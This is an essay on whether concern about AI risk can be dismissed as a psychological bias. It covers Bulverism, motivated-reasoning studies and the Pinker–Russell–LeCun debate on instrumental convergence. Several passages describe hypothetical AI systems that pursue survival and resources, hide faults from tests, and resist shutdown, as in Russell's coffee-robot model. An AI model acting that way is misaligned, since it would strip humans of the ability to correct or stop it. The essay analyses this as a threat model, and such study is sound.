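# Is concern about AI risk a bias of technologists? Psychologising in the AI policy debate

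## Psychologising and the dispute over AI risk

The dispute over AI risk is about how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or permanently take control from humans. Fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs are separate harms, though they come up in the same policy debates. Some researchers, executives and politicians think the risk is serious (the worried), and others think it is negligible or overstated (the sceptics). The two camps argue about each other as well as about how AI systems will behave.

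In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that scenarios of AI takeover project a domineering male psychology onto the idea of intelligence. If he is right, the fear comes more from the minds of the people who have it than from anything about machines. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worries about AI risk, has complained of denialism among his fellow AI researchers, some of whom would apparently rather deny that their field can succeed than face the possible consequences of success. Both men also gave arguments that don't depend on anyone's psychology, but people often repeat the psychological diagnoses without the arguments because the diagnoses are easier to repeat.

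Psychologising means explaining why someone holds a view instead of answering their reasons for it. Its opposite is an object-level argument, which addresses the question itself, in this case what AI systems will do.

### The reasons on each side

People who worry about AI risk argue roughly as follows. Engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing down its goals line by line, so its goals may differ from the ones they intended in ways that their tests miss. Suppose such a system can also make long plans and act on them. Whatever its goal, it will do better with more money, computing power and access, and it will fail if somebody switches it off or rewrites the goal. Systems with very different final goals would therefore have much the same intermediate goals of staying running, keeping their final goals intact and gathering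 resources. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, set out this reasoning in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. It does not assume that the system is malicious or craves power. The system could come into conflict with humans because they use resources it could use and can switch it off, and if it were far more capable than they are, it would probably get its way.

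Sceptics dispute this argument on several grounds. Some doubt that capable systems will pursue any goal so single-mindedly. A system can be skilled at many tasks without wanting one outcome above all else, and one that learns from human writing and correction may pick up ordinary restraint along with its skills. Others accept that goals can go astray but expect the errors to appear early and be small, so that engineers can fix them as they did with boilers and aircraft. A third group doubts that one system could overpower everyone else, since its plans would depend on slow-moving factories and institutions, and other AI systems would stand in the way. Some also object that "almost any goal" is a claim about the space of possible goals, and engineers do not pick from that space at random. The worried reply that a system able to recognise a test may hide its faults until late, and that even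 a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous if the system pursuing it is powerful enough. Much of the dispute therefore depends on two questions that have nothing to do with anyone's temperament: whether trained systems will persist with goals against human resistance, and whether anyone would still be able to correct the first serious failure.

### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

Bulverism is the practice of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian apologist, complained about this kind of psychologising in a 1941 magazine column, which he later expanded into an essay called "Bulverism". His examples, according to FEE, an American free-market foundation, came from Freudians and Marxists. The Freudian attributes the opinion that Elizabeth I was a great queen to a mother-complex, and the Marxist attributes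 praise of economic freedom to the speaker's class. Lewis also invented a founder for the habit, Ezekiel Bulver. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father maintain, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother tells his father that he only says so because he is a man, and the boy concludes that refuting people is unnecessary.

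Lewis gave a more useful example. A man does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. Somebody has to check his arithmetic to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying his wishes will not settle it. If the arithmetic is right, his wishes do not matter. If it is wrong, they may well explain the mistake, but only someone who has already checked the figures is entitled to bring them up.

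This rule is hard to apply to AI risk because nobody can complete the calculation. Some of the inputs are guesses about systems that do not exist yet, and competent people who work through the same arguments reach very different estimates. This uncertainty makes psychological explanations more tempting, which may be why intelligent people on both sides use them, but they still cannot replace the calculation.

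Bulverism is closely related to the genetic fallacy, which is to infer that a claim is true or false from the origin of the belief in it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence, but chemists confirmed the structure by other means. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. If a sceptic argues only that people worry about AI because they read too much science fiction when they were young, the argument is worthless, but AI risk may still be negligible.

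### How a debunking argument works

There is a more careful form of the move which is not a fallacy at all. A debunking argument aims at a person's justification for believing something and leaves aside whether the thing is true. With p for the claim in question (say, that AI could end human control), it has this shape:

1. Factor F caused the person's belief that p.
2. F does not track the truth about p: it would have produced the belief whether or not p was true.
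3. So the person's belief that p is unjustified.

The claim that people fear AI because of some factor F, such as ambition, a circle of friends or a salary, needs more evidence than a plausible story, which is easy to invent. Suppose that many technology founders are ambitious and that many of them fear AI. To show that the ambition produces the fear, researchers would have to find out whether equally ambitious people in other fields fear AI as much, and whether less ambitious engineers at the same companies fear it less. The word "because" is also ambiguous. Vavova (2016) points out in *Irrelevant Influences* that it sometimes means that a factor caused the belief and sometimes only that the person would not have held the belief without it.

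An argument of this kind also fails if F does track the truth. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory sustains the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, someone might be accused of fearing AI only because she has spent ten years training models. Ten years among people who share a worry may have distorted her judgement, but training models is also how a person learns what they do. The accusation succeeds only if the accuser can separate those two effects. The same applies to an accusation against a sceptic who has spent ten years building models and is not worried.

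Finally, a debunking argument applies only to people who hold the belief because of F. Others may hold the same belief on other grounds. Alan Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines whose built-in purpose is not the one their makers really want. Neither man's view came from the culture of Silicon Valley. A diagnosis of today's founders could therefore be correct without weakening Wiener's argument.

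Even if the debunking argument succeeds, it leaves open whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. A man who learns that his clock stopped last week loses his reason for thinking it is noon, but gains no reason for thinking it isn't. What he should now believe depends on what else he knows. Similarly, someone who gives up a badly grounded fear of AI may well return to thinking catastrophe very unlikely, if they thought so before. But that earlier belief has causes too, and defending it means returning to the arguments about AI systems' goals, their training and whether they can be switched off.

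### When a suspect cause should shake a belief

Chance facts about people's upbringing and company influence nearly all their beliefs, so such influences cannot all be harmful. Vavova tries to distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones. She calls an influence on a person's belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones (true because of how the world is), while those who trained at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him. A student who happens to join a Bay Area research group where everybody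 expects catastrophe, or a department where nobody does, has the same problem.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a person in Cohen's position could count himself lucky that his upbringing had inclined him to the truth. Vavova answers with an imaginary experiment. Subjects watch a short video and then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. One subject goes home convinced that it works, then learns by email that the video contained subliminal cues for half the subjects. Everyone who saw the cues came to believe what the cues prompted and found the data compelling. The experimenters cannot disclose who was in which group. It would be absurd for the subject to reply that, since pet therapy works and she believes it works, she must have been lucky enough to see the video without cues. She would be relying on the belief that is in doubt. An experimenter,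 however, can reasonably say that she herself was not primed, because she has no evidence that she was, while the subject has evidence that puts her own chance of having been primed at 50 per cent.

White argued that worries of this kind are really about disagreement, so Cohen should be bothered that clever people at Harvard think otherwise. Vavova's counterexample seems decisive. If a dictator brainwashed an entire population, nobody in it would dissent, but its members would still have cause for concern if they found out. White also feared that the worry leads to scepticism about everything, because no one can prove his own reliability without relying on some belief. Vavova therefore proposes a weaker requirement, the Good Independent Reason Principle. Under this principle, a person must revise a belief to the extent that he has good independent reason to think he is mistaken about it,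 where "independent" means setting aside both the belief and the arguments for it. He need not revise it merely because he cannot prove his own reliability.

The principle's implications depend on the details of the case. Cohen thought Harvard was as good a place as Oxford to learn philosophy, so he had to admit that the error might be his, and he should have lost some confidence. If he had known that Harvard's leading figure was charismatic and Oxford's was dull, he could have suspected that charisma had swayed the students at Harvard, and he could have kept his view.

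Most one-line diagnoses in the AI dispute fall far short of this standard. Telling a worried researcher that she would think differently if she had worked elsewhere has force only if there are independent grounds for thinking the other workplace is about as good a place to learn the subject. She may be unable to tell whether it is. Yarandi discusses such grey cases in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, where learning about an influence unsettles a person but doesn't justify giving up the belief. The discovery is then a reason to re-examine it. Someone whose friends all agree with her about AI might do this by spending a month with the best critics.

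### When the audience cannot check the argument

All this assumes that people can work through the reasons themselves. Most legislators and most of the voters who elect them cannot, but legislators still have to vote on AI bills. A senator who hears one expert call a training method dangerous and another call it routine will not settle the point by reading the code. She has to decide whom to believe, and an expert's motives are relevant to how far she should trust his testimony. This is the best case for talking about motives. Lewis's bank balance example does not answer it, because the balance could be checked against the accountant's ledger, whereas a senator at a hearing has mostly the expert's word to go on.

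Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, starts from the problem that people can neither believe everything they hear nor check it all, so they discount some sources as biased. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten clearly played better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You may reasonably give his opinion little weight. That means his praise is not much evidence that Aksel played well, but it doesn't give you a reason to think Aksel played badly.

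Sometimes the bias lies in the choice of witnesses. A juror knows that a lawyer will look for experts who help her side, and may discount their agreement without thinking any of them dishonest. A committee that wanted a particular answer about AI could similarly get it by choosing sincere people who already believed it.

The hard part is establishing that a witness is biased. Ballantyne rejects the argument that "my view is correct and he knows as much as I do, so only bias can explain his error", because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, including people who know far more. That argument is an explicit form of Bulverism. There is better reason to infer bias when someone has seen overwhelming evidence and resists it, as some well-informed members of the Flat Earth Society do, but neither camp in the AI dispute has evidence that strong.

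Or one might reason that somebody in the disagreement must be biased and that it isn't oneself. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has written that he sometimes reasons this way, and admitted that it makes him sound like a bit of a jerk. Ballantyne objects that people see bias in others far more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot, and that looking inward does not help because a biased judgement feels just like a sound one. He compares the thinker to a pilot above 10,000 feet who knows that thin air impairs reasoning without any warning. She needs an oxygen detector, because if she rechecks her fuel calculation, she does so with the same brain.

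The case against Aksel's father is more modest. A factor known to sway judgements of this sort applies to him, and we know of nothing that counteracts it. The inference would still fail if he turned out to be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne adds that one must have actually looked for such a corrective, which people seldom do when they already expect to find bias.

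Money is probably as well documented a source of bias as fatherhood, and Ballantyne counts climate researchers with oil-industry funding among the easy cases. An AI executive at a hearing looks like another easy case, but the direction of his bias is less clear than a father's. A stake in an AI company could tempt him to play the danger down, to keep regulators away, or to play it up, to make the product sound powerful or to load smaller rivals with costs. If the same motive would explain either answer, the senator can't tell from the motive which way to correct, let alone by how much. The job that gives the executive his stake also gives him knowledge that she lacks.

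Ballantyne concludes that people can properly discount their opponents less often than they would like, which is uncomfortable for anyone with firm opinions about AI. When people can't properly discount an opponent, the disagreement itself counts as evidence against their own view, and they should hold that view with less confidence.

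## How to test whether a position is motivated

### What a biased warning is worth

A senator can work out how much an expert's warning is worth if she has some idea of how likely he would be to give it both if the danger is real and if it isn't. Suppose she starts with a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new AI system is dangerous, and an expert tells her that it is. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable his warning is if the system is dangerous than if it is not. If he is four times as likely to warn her when the danger is real, the odds become 4 to 9, a chance of about 31 per cent.

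Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and an expert whose institute lives on donations from frightened people warns her about it. There is a 95 per cent chance he would warn her if the danger were real and an 85 per cent chance if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities is only about 1.1, so his warning raises her estimate to just 11 per cent. Another expert works for the company that makes the system and would lose his bonus by speaking up. There is a 30 per cent chance he would warn her if the danger were real and a 5 per cent chance if it were not. That ratio is 6, so his warning would raise her estimate from 10 to 40 per cent.

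These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such probabilities for real witnesses. The table also shows what the senator should think if each expert keeps quiet.

| Expert | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Her estimate after a warning | Her estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Gains by warning | 95% | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |

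No warning in the table lowers her estimate below 10 per cent. Bias makes the fundraiser's warning uninformative, like the praise from Aksel's father, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. That would require him to be more likely to warn about safe systems than about dangerous ones, which would be strange and would need its own evidence. People who say "he's paid to say that, so it's probably false" haven't provided that evidence. They also tend to miss that the fundraiser's silence would be very informative.

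Showing that he has a motive isn't enough either. If he would warn about a safe system 40 per cent of the time rather than 85, his warning should bring her estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous to 21 per cent. We therefore need to know how much the motive distorts his judgement, which psychologists have spent decades trying to measure in ordinary people.

### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

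Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. On her account, people with a directional goal search memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and accept it only if the case seems good enough to persuade a neutral observer. A student who hopes to do well may recall more of her successes than her failures, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories. Kunda calls this an illusion of objectivity. Even so, people often accept an unwelcome conclusion when they meet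 strong arguments for it.

If Kunda is right, being sincere and having plenty of arguments doesn't show that someone's position in the AI dispute is unmotivated. Motivated people feel objective, and their motives influence their conclusions by leading them to find supporting arguments. A strong motive doesn't show that a position is motivated either, because the facts may have left little room for the motive to influence it.

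Wanting to be right helps to some extent. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to defend their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that this worked only if people knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. What people expect to defend also matters. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Americans read about a 2007 energy law. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, but those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not.

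Intelligence might seem to be a protection. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this by giving 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and then a puzzle. In some versions researchers had tried out a cream for skin rashes, and in others some cities had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Every version used the same figures, and the experimenters reversed the right answer by swapping the column headings. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a handgun version with these numbers:

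| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without | 107 | 21 |

Crime went up in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of those without, so these data support gun control. A common mistake is to compare the number of cities where crime went up (223 with gun control, 107 without) instead of the shares, and conclude that gun control goes with more crime.

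Across all versions, 59 per cent of Kahan's subjects got the answer wrong. Numerate people did better on the skin cream version whatever their politics, but on the handgun version they did better mainly when the right answer suited their side. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who can do the harder calculation do it only when the quick answer threatens a belief their group holds. This would be a problem for the AI dispute, because most of the leading figures on both sides are good with numbers.

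The finding that politically motivated reasoning is stronger in people who are good with numbers has not held up well. By 2023 one independent team, in Australia, had replicated it, while six papers had reported failures and three had reported mixed results. Kahan and Peters replied that small convenience samples don't represent typical Americans. So Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 people, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough, and added four other political topics. Numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics, and the extra polarisation among them was almost exactly zero. However, people were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the right answer when it agreed with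 their side, and skill with numbers did not change that gap.

### The objection from prior beliefs

A difference in how someone judges welcome and unwelcome evidence need not come from a motive. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning by people's prior beliefs instead. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) makes the same objection to the two standard experiments of its time. In one, experimenters describe the same study as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. Both manipulations change more than what the subject would like to be true. A politically unwelcome conclusion usually also contradicts what the person already believes about the facts, and an endorsement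 from a trusted party is itself information.

Two people can disagree about whether a study is sound simply because they started with different beliefs about the question it tests. Suppose one puts the chance that trained AI systems will resist shutdown at 10 per cent and the other puts it at 90. Both then read a study which reports that the systems do resist. Beforehand, each thought the study was as likely to be sound as worthless, where a sound study always gets the right answer and a worthless one is a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the doubter should now put the chance that the study is sound at 17 per cent, and the believer should put it at 64 per cent. To a bystander they would look like partisans grading the evidence by whether it helps their own side, even if both want only to be right.

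*Reasoning about climate change* makes the general point that it can be more reasonable to think a doubtful source is wrong than to think most of what one knows about a subject is wrong. This weakens a common accusation in arguments about AI, that the other side dismisses every result it dislikes. A better test for motivated reasoning is whether such results change that side's confidence at all. In the example, the doubter thinks poorly of the study but still goes from 10 to 25 per cent on the main question, and the believer goes from 90 to 96.

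To address the objection, Stagnaro and colleagues measured what their subjects already believed about each topic. When they controlled for those beliefs, the political gap shrank only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This suggests that prior beliefs explain only a small part of the gap, though a survey question is a crude measure of everything a person thinks about gun control.

### Experiments that remove the other explanations

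In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) designed an experiment in which people received messages that would give a reasoner without motives no evidence about whether the source was reliable. He asked factual questions with numerical answers, such as the American murder rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, given that it was 54 per million in 2008. Each subject gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Subjects estimated the chance that it came from True News, and accurate estimates improved their odds of winning a $10 bonus.

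The subject has just said that the truth is equally likely to be on either side of the guess. For that subject, then, True News and Fake News are equally likely to send the message "higher", and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Differences in prior belief drop out because the message refers to each person's own guess. Thaler writes the general rule in logarithms of odds:

log odds that the source is true, after the message = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive

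The last term measures how much more the person would like the message to be true than false, and φ is how much that preference influences them. The formula is Bayes' rule when φ is zero, but with φ above zero the preference counts like extra evidence. The likelihood ratio in the experiment is 1, so its logarithm is zero, and Thaler attributes any consistent difference between the two messages to the motive.

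In June 2018 he recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 1,300 who finished, 987 passed his attention checks, and 897 of those preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they judged messages that favoured their party to be 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and wider among stronger partisans. Their ratings of messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. Subjects also trusted Fake News more than True News on the political questions, because the false messages reinforced their existing errors. A preregistered replication on a new sample a year later gave the same results.

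Nine points is a modest bias. If the ratings were spread evenly around 50 per cent, it would equal a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of the welcome message, compared with 4 for the disinterested expert. But ten biases of that size in the same direction would multiply to a ratio of about 6.

Other experiments have separated wishes from beliefs more simply. Before the 2016 presidential election, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, asked 900 people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win. Participants changed their forecasts more in response to evidence that favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched what they expected. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes a 2026 experiment by Tyler Hubeny and colleagues, who gave over 600 Americans a fake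 personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Team members accepted flattering claims about their team's country more readily than flattering claims about the other, whether the claims were true or false. Because assignment was random, the teams should not have differed in what they already knew. The result suggests that merely belonging to a group can bias what people believe, even when they have no money at stake.

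Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, are less convinced that party loyalty biases reasoning much. They point out that messages like Thaler's are rare in real life, and they use a different property of Bayes' rule, that the order in which two facts arrive should make no difference to the final belief. Their subjects read about real ballot propositions. Some learned which party's politicians supported a proposition before reading reasons for or against it, and others learned it afterwards. An endorsement from their own party moved people more than twice as much as a good reason did, but it moved them no more when it came first. The endorsements seem to have worked as information without biasing how people read the reasons.

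In a second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those assigned to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Little and Nunnari suggest, more speculatively, that activists and politicians may reason in a more motivated way than voters because they spend their time arguing. If so, there is reason to be cautious about the opinions on AI risk that reach the newspapers, on either side.

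An accusation of motivated reasoning needs several kinds of evidence. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that analyse data, sets out three increasingly demanding standards. A researcher can show that the framing of a question affects the answer just by holding the numbers fixed and changing the subject. She also needs an independent measure of the reasoner's prior beliefs to show that the answers lean towards them. To show motivated reasoning, she needs a step-by-step record of the analysis, in which she might see the reasoner searching harder after an unwelcome result than after a welcome one. People who accuse an opponent of motivated reasoning on social media rarely have more evidence than the opponent's conclusion.

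### How badly people judge other people's motives

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) introduced the term in its title. In three surveys, people rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their seminar classmates and fellow travellers at an airport. Some of those who rated themselves better than average still insisted that the rating was objective after reading how a bias could have affected it. In a final study, people explained their test results in self-serving ways. They called a peer's very similar explanation biased but considered their own unbiased.

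Pronin (2007) later traced the blind spot partly to the trust in introspection that Ballantyne warns against. She also blamed people's habit of assuming that they see reality directly and concluding that anyone who sees things differently must be biased. This habit produces Bulverism even without ill will.

People judge the motives of groups they are in conflict with even more harshly. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, ran five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Each group thought it was motivated more by love for its own people than by hatred of the other side, and that the other side was motivated by hatred. Boston College, where Young works, reported one explanation, which is that people often see members of their own side being kind to one another but see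 their rivals only during conflict. Paying people to be accurate can correct the error.

In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) noted that nobody had replicated the result, and they replicated it in samples of 635 and 641 American partisans. The effect was large both times, and it was still present when 500 of the second group answered again three months later. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more negatively, but they judged their own party's motives no differently.

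None of these researchers asked about AI, but the AI dispute has the same features. Some people who worry about AI think that sceptics could get everyone killed, and some sceptics think that the worriers would stifle a technology that could save millions of lives. An accusation of bad motives is also testimony, so the senator can treat it like the fundraiser's warning. She learns very little from a critic who would call his opponents self-interested or deluded whether or not they were.

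### Six tests for a public position

Nobody can run Thaler's experiment on a particular executive or professor, but critics can check the public record against six questions, each of which can give misleading answers.

1. **Does the view predate the motive?** A salary can't have caused a belief that is ten years older than the job. Dated essays are better evidence than recollections, given what Kunda found about memory. But a view that began innocently may survive on money after the reasons for it have weakened, and Little and Nunnari's second study suggests that people read new evidence differently once they have a side to argue. The opposite mistake is also easy to make. People choose jobs partly because of what they already believe, so an opinion that first appears in print after the hiring may be much older.

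2. **Do people without the motive hold it?** Someone who points out how many of the worried work for AI companies is making the mistake from the handgun puzzle and looking at one cell of the table. A fair comparison needs all four numbers: the worried and the unworried, among people with a stake and people without one. Even then, outsiders may simply have taken the view from insiders, in which case their agreement adds little. And a difference between the groups may reflect knowledge that came with the job.

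3. **Does it move with evidence or with interest?** The informative moments are those when the two pull apart, for example when new results make a danger look smaller while a person's income still depends on its being large. Someone with strong and well-founded earlier beliefs may move very little, and quite properly. Evidence and interest also often change together, because a breakthrough in AI can raise a company's value and the plausible danger in the same week.

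4. **Does the person hold it at a cost?** This is why the company employee's warning took the senator all the way to 40 per cent. A researcher who gives up shares in order to speak freely probably means what she says, but motivated reasoners are sincere too, and sincere people are often wrong. The cost can also be hard to see from outside. Kahan and colleagues point out that an ordinary citizen pays almost nothing for being wrong about a public question, but may lose friends and work by disagreeing with his own circle. An opinion that looks brave to a newspaper reader may be the safest one to hold in the office where the person works.

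5. **Does it make dated predictions?** A person who mainly wants applause can keep his forecasts vague, and a date gives other people a way to catch him out. The trouble is that the predictions which come due first are mostly about how fast AI systems improve, and someone can get those right and still be wrong about whether humans will lose control. Uneventful years are weak evidence as well. If the chance of catastrophe were 2 per cent a year, five quiet years in a row would still happen about 90 per cent of the time. And nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction.

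6. **Would the same diagnosis fit the opposite view equally well?** The senator met this problem with the AI executive, whose stake could pull him either way. This test disposes of a great many diagnoses, but it can be too generous, because an ingenious person can make almost any motive point both ways. Particular facts sometimes break the tie. An internal memo might show which law a company expected to profit from, and after that its motive for supporting that law is no longer ambiguous.

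## The charge of projection: Steven Pinker and Ted Chiang

### Alpha males and elephants

Projection, in psychology, means attributing one's own traits or wishes to someone else without noticing. The best-known charge that people do this to machines comes from Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, an essay for the website Edge. AI dystopias, he wrote, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". They assume that a very clever robot would want to depose its masters. Pinker argued that cleverness is only the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. He attributed the occasional human megalomaniac to natural selection and the testosterone-sensitive brain circuits it produced in our species. He found it telling that many "techno-prophets" never consider an AI that develops "along female lines", good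 at solving problems and with no wish to dominate anyone.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, set out the biology at more length in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, whereas AI systems didn't evolve that way and don't need one, and people can choose the goals that the systems' intelligence serves. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. The elephants show that an animal can be intelligent without being domineering, but not that testosterone is the only thing that leads to domineering behaviour, which one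 would need to know to draw a conclusion about machines.

Pinker's sentence contains a claim about machines and a claim about people. The first is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and its merits do not depend on whether anyone is projecting. The second is that people who worry about AI think otherwise because of their own psychology. As evidence, he offered a resemblance between imaginary robots and ambitious men, and the techno-prophets' silence about female AI. He did not compare the views of domineering engineers with those of mild ones, or men's views with women's.

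The diagnosis is also right only if people who worry about AI believe that intelligence brings ambition. Some do. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling an audience at Davos that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie. Harari was reasoning from evolved animals to machines, and Pinker's criticism fits him well, but it does not fit the technical argument. Bostrom, who named instrumental convergence, shares Pinker's premise that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and calls it the orthogonality thesis. Pinker calls this a fancy restatement of David Hume's distinction between reason and desire. The two sides agree that an intelligent machine need not want power for its own sake, but disagree about whether it would seek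 power as a means to another goal.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell put the case for that in its simplest form when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread, which is probably the clearest public argument on the subject between leading researchers. Russell described a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. The agent is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

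Say the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability p. The expected rewards are then:

- fetch the coffee and ignore the human: 1 − p
- switch off the human, then fetch the coffee: 1

The second plan wins for any p above zero, even though the model includes no hatred, testosterone or survival instinct.

LeCun replied that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard, like a carmaker who left out the brakes. In the model, a safeguard is a penalty h for harming a human, so the second plan is worth 1 − h and loses whenever h is larger than p. LeCun added that the robot has no reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee, that designers could correct the objective whenever trouble appeared, and that a machine built only to stop rogue machines would beat them.

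Zador doubted that killing people would be the best plan. He wrote that a robot with unlimited powers could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he is also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. Zador had in effect found a plan that the penalty doesn't cover. If the robot can guard the switch without losing reward or harming anybody, that plan is worth 1 again, so the designers must penalise it too, and then whatever plan comes next. Russell doubts that anyone can list every such plan. He pointed out that Facebook had once rewarded its system for clicks, which turned out to be the wrong objective. LeCun said that the company had noticed and changed it, as engineers do.

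Yoshua Bengio, who like LeCun helped to found modern deep learning, thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle goals that are slightly wrong. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and Russell would not. That is a disagreement about engineering and about how much risk is tolerable. Russell's model proves that self-protection can arise without any drive towards it, but doesn't establish how often real systems will resemble it. LeCun had a fair point in 2019 when he said that hardly any did, because the systems of the time were not autonomous and carried out what they had learned without pursuing an objective in the world.

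### Pinker's later replies

Pinker has answered the argument about subgoals, though his critics sometimes write as if he hadn't. His 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* calls the scenarios "self-refuting". He argues that they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request.

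Pinker went further in a conversation with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said it is a fallacy that any intelligent system must protect itself in order to reach its goal. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in the toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution built it to serve the colony. The iPhone is a weak example because it makes no plans, but the bee does refute the claim that every goal-directed system puts its own survival first. Instrumental convergence, however, is a claim about survival as a means to a goal. A system should die if that best serves its goal, as the bee does, but much more often it serves its goal by surviving, and then it has a reason to survive.

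Russell answered the charge that AI risk scenarios assume foolish designers by arguing that sensible ones face the same problem. A designer might list a thousand things that people care about and still leave out the colour of the sky, because nobody is now proposing to change it. A powerful optimiser will tend to push whatever is missing from the list to an extreme if that helps it achieve what is on the list. Pinker replied that if the world is too complex and people are too unpredictable for engineers to foresee every failure, a machine couldn't reliably outwit people either. This seems to me his best argument, and it doesn't depend on his claim that people who fear AI are projecting alpha-male psychology onto it.

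Russell also said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed the danger was a will to dominate. Pinker kept the diagnosis anyway, and in 2022 he was still writing of an "alpha-male lust for domination" in the exchange reproduced in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. He put it more mildly in a 2023 Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, saying that because intelligence and the desire to dominate come together in humans, it is easy to project human flaws onto other intelligent systems.

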